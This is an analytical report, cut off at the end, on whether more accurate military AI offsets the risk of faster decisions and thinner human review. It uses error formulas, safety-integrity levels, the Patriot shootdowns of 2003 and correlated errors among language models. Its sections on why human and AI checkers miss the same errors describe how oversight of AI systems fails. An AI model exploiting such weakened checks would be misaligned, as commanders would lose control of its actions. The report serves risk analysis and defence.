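# Whether lower error rates per decision offset faster decision tempo in automated conflict

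## What would it mean for accuracy to offset speed?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify what their sensors detect, propose targets, guide weapons and respond to cyberattacks. A more capable system may make a smaller share of these decisions wrongly, but it also lets a force decide sooner and more often, with fewer people reviewing the results. Faster decisions and less review can therefore offset some or all of the reduction in mistakes. This matters most where a mistake could cause escalation (an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict) that no responsible leader wanted.

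In a hypothetical case, a coastal command watches a disputed strait. Its staff judges 40 radar contacts a day to be hostile or harmless and gets one in a hundred wrong. Two officers review every judgement and catch nine errors in ten, so a wrong judgement gets past them about once every 25 days. The command then buys a system that is wrong only once in a thousand judgements. The system is fast enough to cover the small boats and drones that the staff never had time for, and to reassess each contact as it moves, so it makes 4,000 judgements a day. The officers can now only skim these, and they catch half the errors. The command therefore acts on two wrong judgements a day, fifty times as many as before, even though the system's error rate is a tenth of the staff's.

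If the system had kept to the original 40 contacts, half as many errors would have got through, even with the weaker checking. The outcome depends on how far the error rate per decision falls (the probability that one decision is wrong in a way that matters for escalation), how far decision tempo rises (the number of consequential decisions per unit of time), and what share of errors the checking still catches.

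In the United States, the pressure is towards speed. In June 2026, President Donald Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Its planners want initial operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

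### What counts as a decision

A decision here is any judgement, by a person or a program, that changes what a force does next. Examples include firing, classifying a contact, recommending a target, raising an alert and striking back at a hostile computer network. These decisions differ in what the opponent can see and how quickly they happen. An opponent can't see a wrong classification until somebody acts on it, but can see an alert that sends aircraft off their bases, even if nobody has fired. A cyber response may be over before anyone on duty has read the log.

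One mistake often carries through several decisions. On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that destroys air-defence systems. The crew fired on the system's recommendation, killing both airmen. Other safeguards failed at the same time, according to Kelsey Atherton in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The jet's friend-or-foe signal did not get through, and the crew could not see the wider air picture because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. In another incident of the same war, a Patriot misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator agreed "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", and the missile killed the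 pilot.

An analyst can count a wrong shot as one error or as three separate errors in classification, recommendation and approval. Any comparison of a human staff with a machine has to count the same way for both. Otherwise a system that splits one judgement into a hundred small ones will look more accurate for that reason alone.

### Levels of human involvement

The usual terms come from the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) and from academics, who describe a person as "in" or "on" the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches the two sets of terms and adds examples. It also notes that a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

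At the lowest level, called decision support, software sorts information and proposes courses of action, and people choose and carry them out. The directive covers weapon systems, and it is unclear where advisory software would fall under it. But in the recent war in Iran, AI was already advising on steps before and after aiming a weapon.

Next, a person in the loop approves each act. The Pentagon's closest term is a semi-autonomous weapon, which is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, so one approval may cover many shots. Just Security raises the case of a drone swarm sent against a formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the original approval still covers hunting the individual tanks.

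An operator who supervises a system and can veto its actions is "on the loop." The system selects and engages targets by itself, and the operator can step in to end an engagement. If the operator does nothing, the system fires, whereas a system that requires approval would hold its fire. An operator who is too busy or confused to respond therefore prevents an attack only when the system requires approval.

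Full autonomy removes the supervisor. Once somebody has activated the weapon, it selects and engages targets without further human input. The Israeli Harpy drone, which hunts radar emitters, arguably met this description in the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence has attributed the same ability to the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. (The Pentagon's own definition of an autonomous weapon takes in the supervised kind as well.)

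These levels are partly settings, which a force can change without buying anything. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. After 2003 the US Army made its use of the Patriot more cautious. Crews may now engage aircraft only in manual mode, though they typically leave ballistic missiles to the automatic mode. A force under pressure could just as easily make a setting less cautious, which would sharply increase its tempo without changing its error rate in testing.

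The directive has two gaps that matter for speed. It leaves out cyberspace capabilities, where a response can be fastest. Its central standard, that people must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", also has no agreed definition. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

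### Why a wrong strike is not the same as an escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, counts an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict as escalation only if it crosses a line that at least one side considers significant. Introducing a single new weapon may therefore count as escalation, while dropping more bombs on the same kind of target may not.

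The study separates three mechanisms of escalation. In deliberate escalation, a side hits harder to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal. In inadvertent escalation, a side intentionally does something it does not consider escalatory, but the enemy does. Accidental escalation starts with an operator's mistake, such as bombing the wrong target or straying across a border, or with leaders who set poor rules of engagement or fail to control their forces.

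So escalation does not depend only on whether a strike hits the right target. The Patriot battery killed two allied airmen by mistake, and Britain stayed in the war on the same side. In Bosnia in 1995, late in NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles to attack an air-defence target purely because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders read the first use of cruise missiles in the conflict as a major escalation. Yet nobody had misidentified the target, and the strike would have passed a test of whether weapons go where planners intend.

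Greater accuracy in the ordinary sense (seeing what is there, hitting what one aims at) therefore mainly reduces accidental escalation. To prevent inadvertent escalation, a system would have to judge where the opponent's lines are, and the RAND study gives a reason to doubt that this only requires better intelligence. In many cases the opponent has not formed a view until the event occurs, so the system has no existing view to identify beforehand. Meanwhile, forces with more speed and range can cross such lines faster.

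Deliberate escalation can also rest on an error. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated an incoming American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reported it as a malfunction. If he had passed the warning on and his superiors had launched a nuclear strike, they would have escalated deliberately because of a machine's error.

### The two positions

The hopeful position starts from the fact that tired, angry or undertrained soldiers make mistakes that cost lives. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay that sets out both sides of the debate for nuclear weapons, allows that algorithms might do better. The Economist's *Once were warriors* makes a similar argument for the battlefield, where drones working with a crewed aircraft may analyse a situation in a split second better than people, who are prone to fear, rage and exhaustion.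 If accidental wars begin when somebody misreads a radar screen, a system that reads it more accurately would remove the cause.

Supporters of this position also argue that software can give leaders back some of the time lost to faster missiles by recognising sooner whether a missile has been launched. They add that armed forces have strong reasons to be careful, since they want weapons that work and leaders who keep control over escalation.

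Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, made the best-known case for the opposite view in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). Machines react faster than humans, which gives a force that uses them an advantage and makes its rivals want them too. Chinese military academics have speculated about a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat outruns human decision-making. Accidents could then make a conflict spiral out of control. Scharre compares this to the stock market, where trading algorithms have produced crashes within minutes. The military equivalent would be a "flash war". Regulators can halt trading in a share whose price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such mechanism. In a later interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Scharre said the tempo of war might exceed human limits in perhaps several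 decades.

Peter Roberts of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think-tank, made the same point more bluntly in the institute's *Autonomous weapons*, saying that if humans make bad decisions, AI systems will too, "just faster".

The two camps disagree largely about what a force does with the time it saves. Someone who shares Scharre's worry can accept that the machine errs less often per decision. Suppose software spots an incoming aircraft four minutes earlier than a human operator would. A commander can spend those minutes finding out who is flying it, or can fire four minutes sooner. Checking lowers the chance of a mistake and leaves more time to correct one, whereas firing sooner gives up that time. Competition pushes commanders to fire sooner, though fear of the consequences pushes them to check first.

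"Truly inadvertent wars are rare", according to the MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents*, and there are few examples of wars that broke out without policymakers' authorization. This suggests that a single wrong shot seldom starts a war by itself, which weakens the case for alarm. But it also means that better perception would prevent fewer accidental wars than the hopeful position implies. And if past incidents stayed small because leaders had time to decide against war, the record offers little reassurance about a future in which leaders have less time.

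### A rough ratio

A simple test is to multiply the probability of error in one decision by the number of decisions, then divide by the number of opportunities for correction. Accuracy has offset speed if the result is lower after automation than before. An opportunity for correction, or checkpoint, is a point at which a person or machine can review a decision and stop it before the action becomes irreversible. Dividing by the number of checkpoints is a simplification, because a checkpoint's value depends on its catch rate, the share of errors it actually stops, which is zero for an officer who approves everything.

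Tests against known answers can measure the error probability, but only if the test conditions resemble those of the war. A tolerable error rate can become deadly when conditions change, even if the equipment stays the same. The US Army sent its Patriots to Iraq expecting heavy missile attack. In the first 30 days, there were 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to engage. A force that mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile would have made about four such mistakes that month, compared with nine real attacks.

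The number of decisions should be the easiest term to measure, because machines keep logs, but the number made before automation is harder to establish. A fair comparison needs a count of the human staff's decisions, using the same definition of a decision, and has to include the new decisions that nobody used to make.

As the F/A-18 case shows, a count of signatures is poor evidence of opportunities for correction. A force could instead plant known errors among recommendations arriving at wartime pace and record how many its reviewers stop.

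Measuring errors per engagement can hide a rise in errors across a campaign. The Department of Defense wants the probability and consequences of unintended engagements reduced to "acceptable levels", but the Department does not specify in its definition whether that means per engagement or per campaign. The distinction hardly matters if the number of engagements is fixed. If the number grows a hundredfold, a system can meet the per-engagement standard and still fail the per-campaign one.

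The ratio also does not measure escalation risk, because it treats all errors alike and omits the enemy's response. The think tank CNAS (2022) defines escalation risk as the probability and consequence of an enemy responding to one's actions with more intense force or a wider confrontation. Estimates of that risk can draw on past crises and wargames, but not on tests of one's own equipment. Even one's own side's reactions are hard to predict. When RAND published *Dangerous Thresholds*, after decades of American thought about escalation, US analysts could not say with certainty how their own government would react if someone deliberately destroyed its satellites.

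## How far must the error rate fall to make up for more decisions and fewer checks?

Dividing by the number of checkpoints is impossible for a fully automated force, which has none. It also understates what good checks achieve. If two reviewers in turn each catch 80% of the errors that reach them, only 4% of the original errors remain, whereas dividing by two would leave 50%.

### Counting the errors that get through

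Suppose a force makes N decisions in a given period and gets a share p of them wrong, so that it makes N × p errors. A checkpoint with catch rate c lets through a share 1 − c of the errors that reach it. If k checkpoints all have this catch rate, and each misses errors independently of the others, the average number of errors that get past all of them is:

expected uncaught errors = N × p × (1 − c)ᵏ

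With no checkpoints the last term equals 1, and every error gets through.

With an average of one error a day, some days will have none and others will have several. If errors occur independently, the chance of at least one uncaught error in a period is about 1 − e^(−E), where E is the expected number of uncaught errors in that period. When E is small, the chance is almost equal to E. It is 63% when E is 1 and 95% when E is 3.

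In an invented example, a staff makes 100 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong. Two checks each catch 80% of the errors that reach them. An automated system then replaces the staff and gets only 0.01% of its decisions wrong, but it has no checks. Fewer errors get through than before if the force still makes 100 decisions a day, but more get through if it uses the system to make 10,000.

| | Staff | System, 10,000 decisions | System, 100 decisions |
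| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors made per day | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Share that gets past the checks | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Uncaught errors per day | 0.04 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one in a day | 4% | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one in 30 days | 70% | nearly 100% | 26% |

At 10,000 decisions a day, the system is 100 times as accurate as the staff but makes 25 times as many uncaught errors. To break even, its error rate has to fall enough to offset both the increase in decisions and the increase in the share of errors that gets past the checks. Decisions rise 100-fold and that share rises 25-fold, from 4% to 100%. Multiplying the two, the system would have to be 2,500 times as accurate as the staff, which means one error in 250,000 decisions.

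The force could also restore the checks. If both again caught 80% of errors, the system would let through 0.04 errors a day, the same as the staff. A single check would have to catch 96% to match that. Either catch rate would be hard to sustain at that volume, as with the coastal command's officers.

If the force only makes the same 100 decisions sooner, the system is four times safer than the staff without any checks at all. It could make up to 400 decisions a day before it lost that advantage. Speed does not appear in the formula: a decision that takes a second counts the same as one that takes an hour. In this model speed does harm only when the force uses it to decide more often or check less. (That leaves out the time available to call an action back, which speed can reduce even if the number of decisions stays the same.)

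The percentages in the table, unlike the averages, depend on errors occurring independently. Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every other weapon of the same type. Errors may therefore cluster. A system that averages one uncaught error a day might make none for 99 days and 100 on the next. The chance of at least one uncaught error on any given day would then be 1% instead of 63%, but the bad day would be far worse. According to Scharre, the damage would depend on how fast the weapons engage and how long a person takes to correct them.

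### Risk per decision, per hour and per war

The choice between a per-engagement and a per-campaign standard matters here too, because the busy system makes fewer uncaught errors per decision than the staff (one in 10,000 against four) but 25 times as many per day.

The risk per war depends on how long the war lasts. Suppose victory takes a fixed 10,000 decisions. The staff makes them in 100 days and lets through four errors, while the system makes them in one day and lets through one. But if the war lasts 100 days in either case and the system keeps deciding at the same rate, it lets through 100 errors. It matches the staff only if its speed ends the war 25 times sooner, on the fourth day.

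A fixed list of targets fairly describes some operations, such as an opening attack on air defences whose positions the attacker already knows. It describes a whole war less well. Governments may not give up or settle any sooner when their opponent works through targets faster, and a force with spare capacity can find more targets. In a standoff, such as a long watch over a disputed strait, there is no war to shorten. The force makes decisions every day for years, so the relevant measure is its risk per year.

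Even when a shorter war contains fewer errors, they come closer together. The staff in the example makes an uncaught error about every 25 days, which gives leaders time to explain each one before the next. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the risk of war between great powers into the rate at which crises escalate and the rate at which leaders defuse them. On this account, the risk was high throughout the Cold War, and leaders kept it from leading to war, sometimes only barely. The paper leaves open whether leaders would do as well with faster forces, since AI may help crisis management as much as it hinders it.

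### How safety engineers account for frequent use

Engineers who build safety equipment for factories and power plants have to choose between the same units. Their main international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, covers devices such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. An event that requires the device to respond is called a "demand". Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that the standard separates functions that face a demand less than once a year from those that face one more often or continuously. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives furnace burner control and aircraft fly-by-wire control as examples of continuous use.

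If a rarely used shutdown device breaks, it creates no hazard until it is next needed, and a routine test may find the fault first. Engineers therefore measure the probability that the device will fail when needed. If fly-by-wire control fails, the aircraft may be in danger at once, so engineers measure dangerous failures per hour. The certification company Intertek (2026) and the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs both list four bands, called safety integrity levels (SIL), for each measure.

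| Level | Rare use: failures per demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

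The two columns roughly agree at one demand a year, because a year has 8,760 hours. A device that fails on one demand in 2,000 belongs in SIL 3 if demands come every few years. If they came every hour, the device would fail about once in 2,000 hours, which is fifty times the highest rate that even SIL 1 allows.

For rarely used devices, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the frequency of hazardous events by multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure per demand. The formula for uncaught errors has the same form. A checkpoint faces a demand whenever an error reaches it, and it fails when it lets the error through. If demands rise tenfold, the probability of failure must fall to a tenth to keep the frequency of hazardous events the same. Lundteigen and Rausand question why the boundary between rare and frequent use is set at exactly one demand a year, and they note that the per-demand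 measure can also work for some devices used more often. A force that makes thousands of decisions a day is so far beyond this boundary that its exact position hardly matters.

One error in 10,000 puts the invented system on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, a strong rating on the per-demand scale. But one uncaught error a day is about 0.04 an hour, some 4,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. The staff's rate is about 170 times the same limit. The comparison is loose, because a dangerous failure in a furnace can kill someone directly, whereas most wrong military decisions do not widen a war. Still, advertising a busy targeting system by its accuracy per decision means using a measure meant for equipment that rarely has to act.

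Another difference is that the failures in the table are mostly failures to act. Engineers count needless activations separately, as "spurious trips". These can also be hazardous. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a railway signalling system that trips for no reason, so people have to direct the trains by hand and may send two onto the same section of track. In most plants, a needless shutdown is still safer than a failure to shut down, but a weapon that activates needlessly may be more dangerous than one that fails to act.

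Some military equipment needs both measures. An early-warning satellite may never face a real missile attack, so the probability of failure per demand is a suitable measure of its ability to detect one. But the satellite watches all the time, so its false alarms should be measured as a rate per hour or per year.

### When the checks miss the same errors

Multiplying the checks' miss rates together works only if the checks miss errors independently. Two officers looking at the same blurred radar picture may well overlook the same mistake. Reliability engineers describe this with a "beta factor", the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with other components. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, heat and poor maintenance among the typical causes. The IEC (2010) method for quantifying such failures covers hardware, so applying it to errors of judgement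 extends it beyond its original scope.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, make that extension for AI systems that audit other AI systems. In their model, a shared cause makes all the checkers miss an error with probability γ. If that does not happen, each checker misses the error independently with probability q. The share of errors that gets past k checkers is then:

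γ + (1 − γ) × qᵏ

Adding checkers shrinks qᵏ towards zero but leaves γ untouched, so the share of errors that gets through can never fall below γ. The beta factor is γ divided by the share of errors that a single checker misses. For checkers that each catch 80%, the formula gives these results:

| Beta factor | One check | Two checks | Three checks | Five checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
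| 10% | 20% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 20% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

If half of each checker's misses have a cause that all the checkers share, the second check still removes almost half of the remaining errors, but the third removes hardly any. The busy system in the example would let through at least 0.1 errors a day, however many such checkers the force added. To reduce the rate further, the force would have to make fewer decisions, improve the system or find checkers with different weaknesses.

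The staff's checks may also fail together, which would reduce the accuracy the machine needs. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) sets out equations from THERP, a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants, for how much one human failure raises the chance of the next. For a second reviewer who would normally miss 20% of errors, "low" dependence on the first reviewer raises the figure to 24% and "high" dependence raises it to 60%. With high dependence, the invented staff would let through 0.12 errors a day, and the unchecked system would have to be about 830 times as accurate as the staff, down from 2,500. If the second reviewer missed everything the first one missed, the requirement would fall to 500.

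These values are little more than conventions. Yang and Park report that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Their own first estimates of the dependence between pairs of actions, from students running a simulated reactor, ranged from 20% to 100%, but each estimate rested on only one or two cases in which the same student failed at both actions.

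American guidance for nuclear analysts also suggests that they should not put the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence below about 1 in 100,000 without a justification, since something as ordinary as a heart attack could defeat a whole chain of human checks. At that limit, a force whose people made and checked 10,000 decisions a day would average one uncaught error every ten days, no matter how many reviewers it hired. That is more than twice the rate of the small staff in the example. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, object to treating the limit as absolute. It may have begun as a prompt to look harder for hidden links between failures. If analysts apply it everywhere, an operation with two or three chances to recover from an error gets the same estimated probability of failure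 as one with four or five.

A second checker from a different supplier helps less than it would if the two failed independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why programs written by separate teams still fail together. Some cases are harder than others, so when the first program fails, the case is probably hard and the second is more likely to fail too. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands will therefore generally fail together more often than once in a million. An enemy who builds decoys is trying to produce such hard cases. Littlewood and Rushby add that a different second program may still bring a large improvement, though it is hard to tell how large in any particular system.

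Current language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing would have given 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them on different designs. A force that buys more accurate systems may therefore lower its error rate per decision while making its automated checks less independent.

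In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. By a formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander use for panels of auditors, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent people.

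Correlations between pairs of models can still understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have got those right. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With so few problems, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

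However, a checkpoint requires only a reason to stop, such as disagreement between two models, whereas a vote has to produce the right answer. On Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, stopping at every disagreement would have flagged about 40% of the cases in which both models were wrong. Stopping also causes delay, including on decisions that the first model had right.

The mechanism that combines the checks can fail too. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three language models read chemical hazard statements and combined their answers by majority vote. On the harder substances, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the middle one made 7 in 69 and the worst made 30 in 70. The vote failed once in 70 runs, which was much better than the worst model but not clearly better than the best. They calculated that if the voting step itself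 failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. A military veto has the same weakness. If jamming stops one veto in twenty from reaching the weapon, at least 5% of the errors get through, however good the reviewers are.

Errors that all checkers miss are hard to detect from the checkers' own results. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* gives a classic method for two proofreaders who work independently. It estimates the total number of errors by multiplying the numbers that each reader found and dividing by the number that both found. If each finds 80 errors and 64 of them are the same, the estimate is 100, of which the pair missed four. But if there are 100 errors and half of each reader's misses have a shared cause, each still finds about 80, with about 71 in common. The method then estimates that the pair missed about one error, when they missed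 about eleven. A force that judged its checks by how well its reviewers agreed would also underestimate the errors they missed.

Littlewood and Rushby describe one arrangement in which multiplying probabilities is justified. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of code, which had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Its hard-wired backup is so simple that it might have no design faults. If the chance that the backup has a fault is 1 in 100, then the chance that design faults defeat both systems on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. The military counterpart would be a simple lock that keeps a weapon from firing outside a set area. It could stop a strike across a border, but not one on the wrong ship inside the area, because no check that simple can tell whether a ship is hostile.

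## Does average accuracy capture the rare errors that cause escalation?

A count of uncaught errors gives every error the same weight. In the disputed strait, reporting an airliner as an attacking bomber counts the same as logging a fishing boat as a cargo ship.

Suppose two systems each judge 10,000 contacts a month. System A gets 100 wrong, and each error leads to a wasted patrol. System B gets ten wrong. Nine of those also lead to wasted patrols, but in the tenth it reports an airliner as a bomber. If a wasted patrol counts as one unit of harm and the airliner error counts as 1,000, System B causes about ten times as much harm as System A, even though it is more accurate.

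| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99.9% |
| Minor errors a month (severity 1) | 100 | 9 |
| Grave errors a month (severity 1,000) | 0 | 1 |
| Severity-weighted risk | 100 | 1,009 |

Severity-weighted risk is the expected number of errors of each kind, multiplied by the average harm that one such error does, and added up. For N decisions it is:

severity-weighted risk = N × (p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …)

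Here p₁ is the probability that a decision contains the first kind of error, s₁ is the severity of that error, and so on for the other kinds.

The 1,000 is a guess, but the command can rank the two systems without an exact figure, because System B is riskier if losing one airliner is worse than wasting 91 patrols. Most wrong shots do not widen a war, so for escalation, an error's severity has to be an average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. An error with one chance in 100 of starting a clash that counts as 100,000 also has a severity of 1,000. That chance is probably higher in a crisis than in a quiet month, so the same error can become more severe even if the system does not change.

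Average accuracy barely reflects rare errors with very large consequences. Suppose one contact in 10,000 is of an unusual kind, such as an airliner off its route with a broken transponder, and a system gets half of these wrong. These errors add only 0.005 percentage points to its error rate, and a test on 1,000 randomly chosen contacts has a 90% chance of including no contacts of this kind. If the developers halve the errors on ordinary contacts, accuracy visibly improves, but the rare, serious errors remain just as frequent.

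### Base rates and the Patriot

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They destroyed eight and probably the ninth. But they also shot down the British Tornado and the US Navy F/A-18, even though they were assigned only to stop ballistic missiles and to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

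The Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. This ratio is a base rate, which measures how common each kind of object is among everything the system detects. If a system recognises every missile but misidentifies 0.1% of friendly aircraft as missiles, it will produce four false targets for each real one.

| Friendly aircraft misidentified as missiles | False targets per real one | Share of targets that are real |
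| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 40 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 20% |
| 0.01% | 0.4 | 71% |
| 0.001% | 0.04 | 96% |

The system with the 0.1% rate is right about 99.9% of the time. A system that labelled every contact a friendly aircraft would never stop a missile, but it would be right 99.98% of the time.

The Army expected a heavy missile attack, so it gave its crews a largely automatic operating protocol and trained them to trust the software. If missiles had been as common as aircraft, a 0.1% misidentification rate would have produced one false target for every 1,000 real ones, and a crew that approved every recommendation would almost always have been right. With 4,000 aircraft for every missile, the same error rate would produce four false targets for every real one, and the same crew would be wrong four times in five.

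The Patriot's actual rate of fatal errors was far below 0.1%, with two shootdowns in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. About 60 Patriot units were in the field, so many could observe the same flight, and the Board estimated that the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. If there were two million, the Patriots made one fatal error per million observations. Few tests of average accuracy could distinguish that rate from zero. But the Patriots engaged only 11 targets, nine missiles and the two aircraft, so the errors made up 18% of engagements. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) puts the share of friendly-fire incidents at 25%, counting a third incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery.

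The errors arose in unusual conditions. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles that did not exist. A test with a single battery could not have revealed this fault, which Ding links to the loss of the F/A-18. In the Tornado's case, testers had already found that the system might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or added it to operator training. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The equipment for telling friend from foe had also performed poorly in many exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Testing can therefore reveal a rare error without leading anyone to correct it. The Board recommended giving operators more control over what a battery does.

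### How many tests a rare error requires

An army may want to show by testing that a system makes a grave error less than once in a million decisions. If the probability of such an error is p, the chance of running n independent tests without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n tests without an error, the army can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. To get that limit down to one in a million, it needs three million tests without an error. If one test fails, it needs about 4.7 million tests in total, with no further errors.

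Running three million tests at one a minute, day and night, would take nearly six years. Ten thousand tests without a failure would take a week, but would only show that the failure rate is probably below one in 3,300. A system within that limit that makes 10,000 decisions a day could still make three grave errors a day. Simulation can quickly supply millions of useful tests if the simulated contacts resemble real ones. After a software update, the army would also need a reason to believe the earlier results still apply.

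Civil aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Showing by testing alone that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 machines running continuously.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, do not solve the problem because they also need too much testing. Another possible solution, combining separately written programs, depends on the programs failing independently,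 and the researchers found no adequate basis for assuming this.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a wider range of evidence, including models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They found that combining the evidence can justify a stronger claim than testing alone, but still not a claim of an extremely low failure rate for complex software. Ashmore (2014), writing from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, offered a partial exception in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

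These limits apply to what tests can show, and a system may be much safer than that. Nobody has tested human staffs three million times either. But a slower force can tolerate more uncertainty about its error rate. A grave error that occurs once in a million decisions would happen about every 27 years in a staff that makes 100 decisions a day, and every 100 days at 10,000 decisions a day.

### When the war differs from the test

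The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the decisions the system will face. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of testing from public benchmarks, which compare what models can do, and from fault-finding tests, which are designed to make them fail. Neither necessarily gives the failure rate in use. A force that hires experts to attack its targeting system may discover faults worth fixing, but it cannot treat the share of successful attacks as an error rate. The rule also assumes that failures are independent, but a language model's failures are not always independent, because earlier parts of a conversation can affect later ones.

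Military tests can be unrealistic in ways that make a system look better. Ding describes sea trials of Aegis, the US Navy's automated ship-defence system, in which threats came only from a predictable area and aircraft leaving the test area alerted the crews that something was about to happen.

In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running as long as this crew did.

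Better testing would narrow this gap but not close it. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted by Brookings, argues that battlefield data will always vary more than the sample developers use to build and test a system.

An enemy makes the sample even less representative. Suppose that in ordinary use a system misreads one image in a million because of a particular pattern of light and shade. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every decoy and cause the error at will, so the error rate measured in testing no longer predicts the rate in combat. Enemies would usually look for errors that hide their own forces or waste the other side's missiles, and they may not want to widen the war. But an error that wastes missiles can also widen the war, for example if a decoy draws fire into a neutral country's waters.

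### Has reliability kept pace with accuracy?

Tests of current AI agents are much too small to measure one-in-a-million failures, but they can show whether more accurate agents are also more reliable in other respects. The agents in these tests are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a database.

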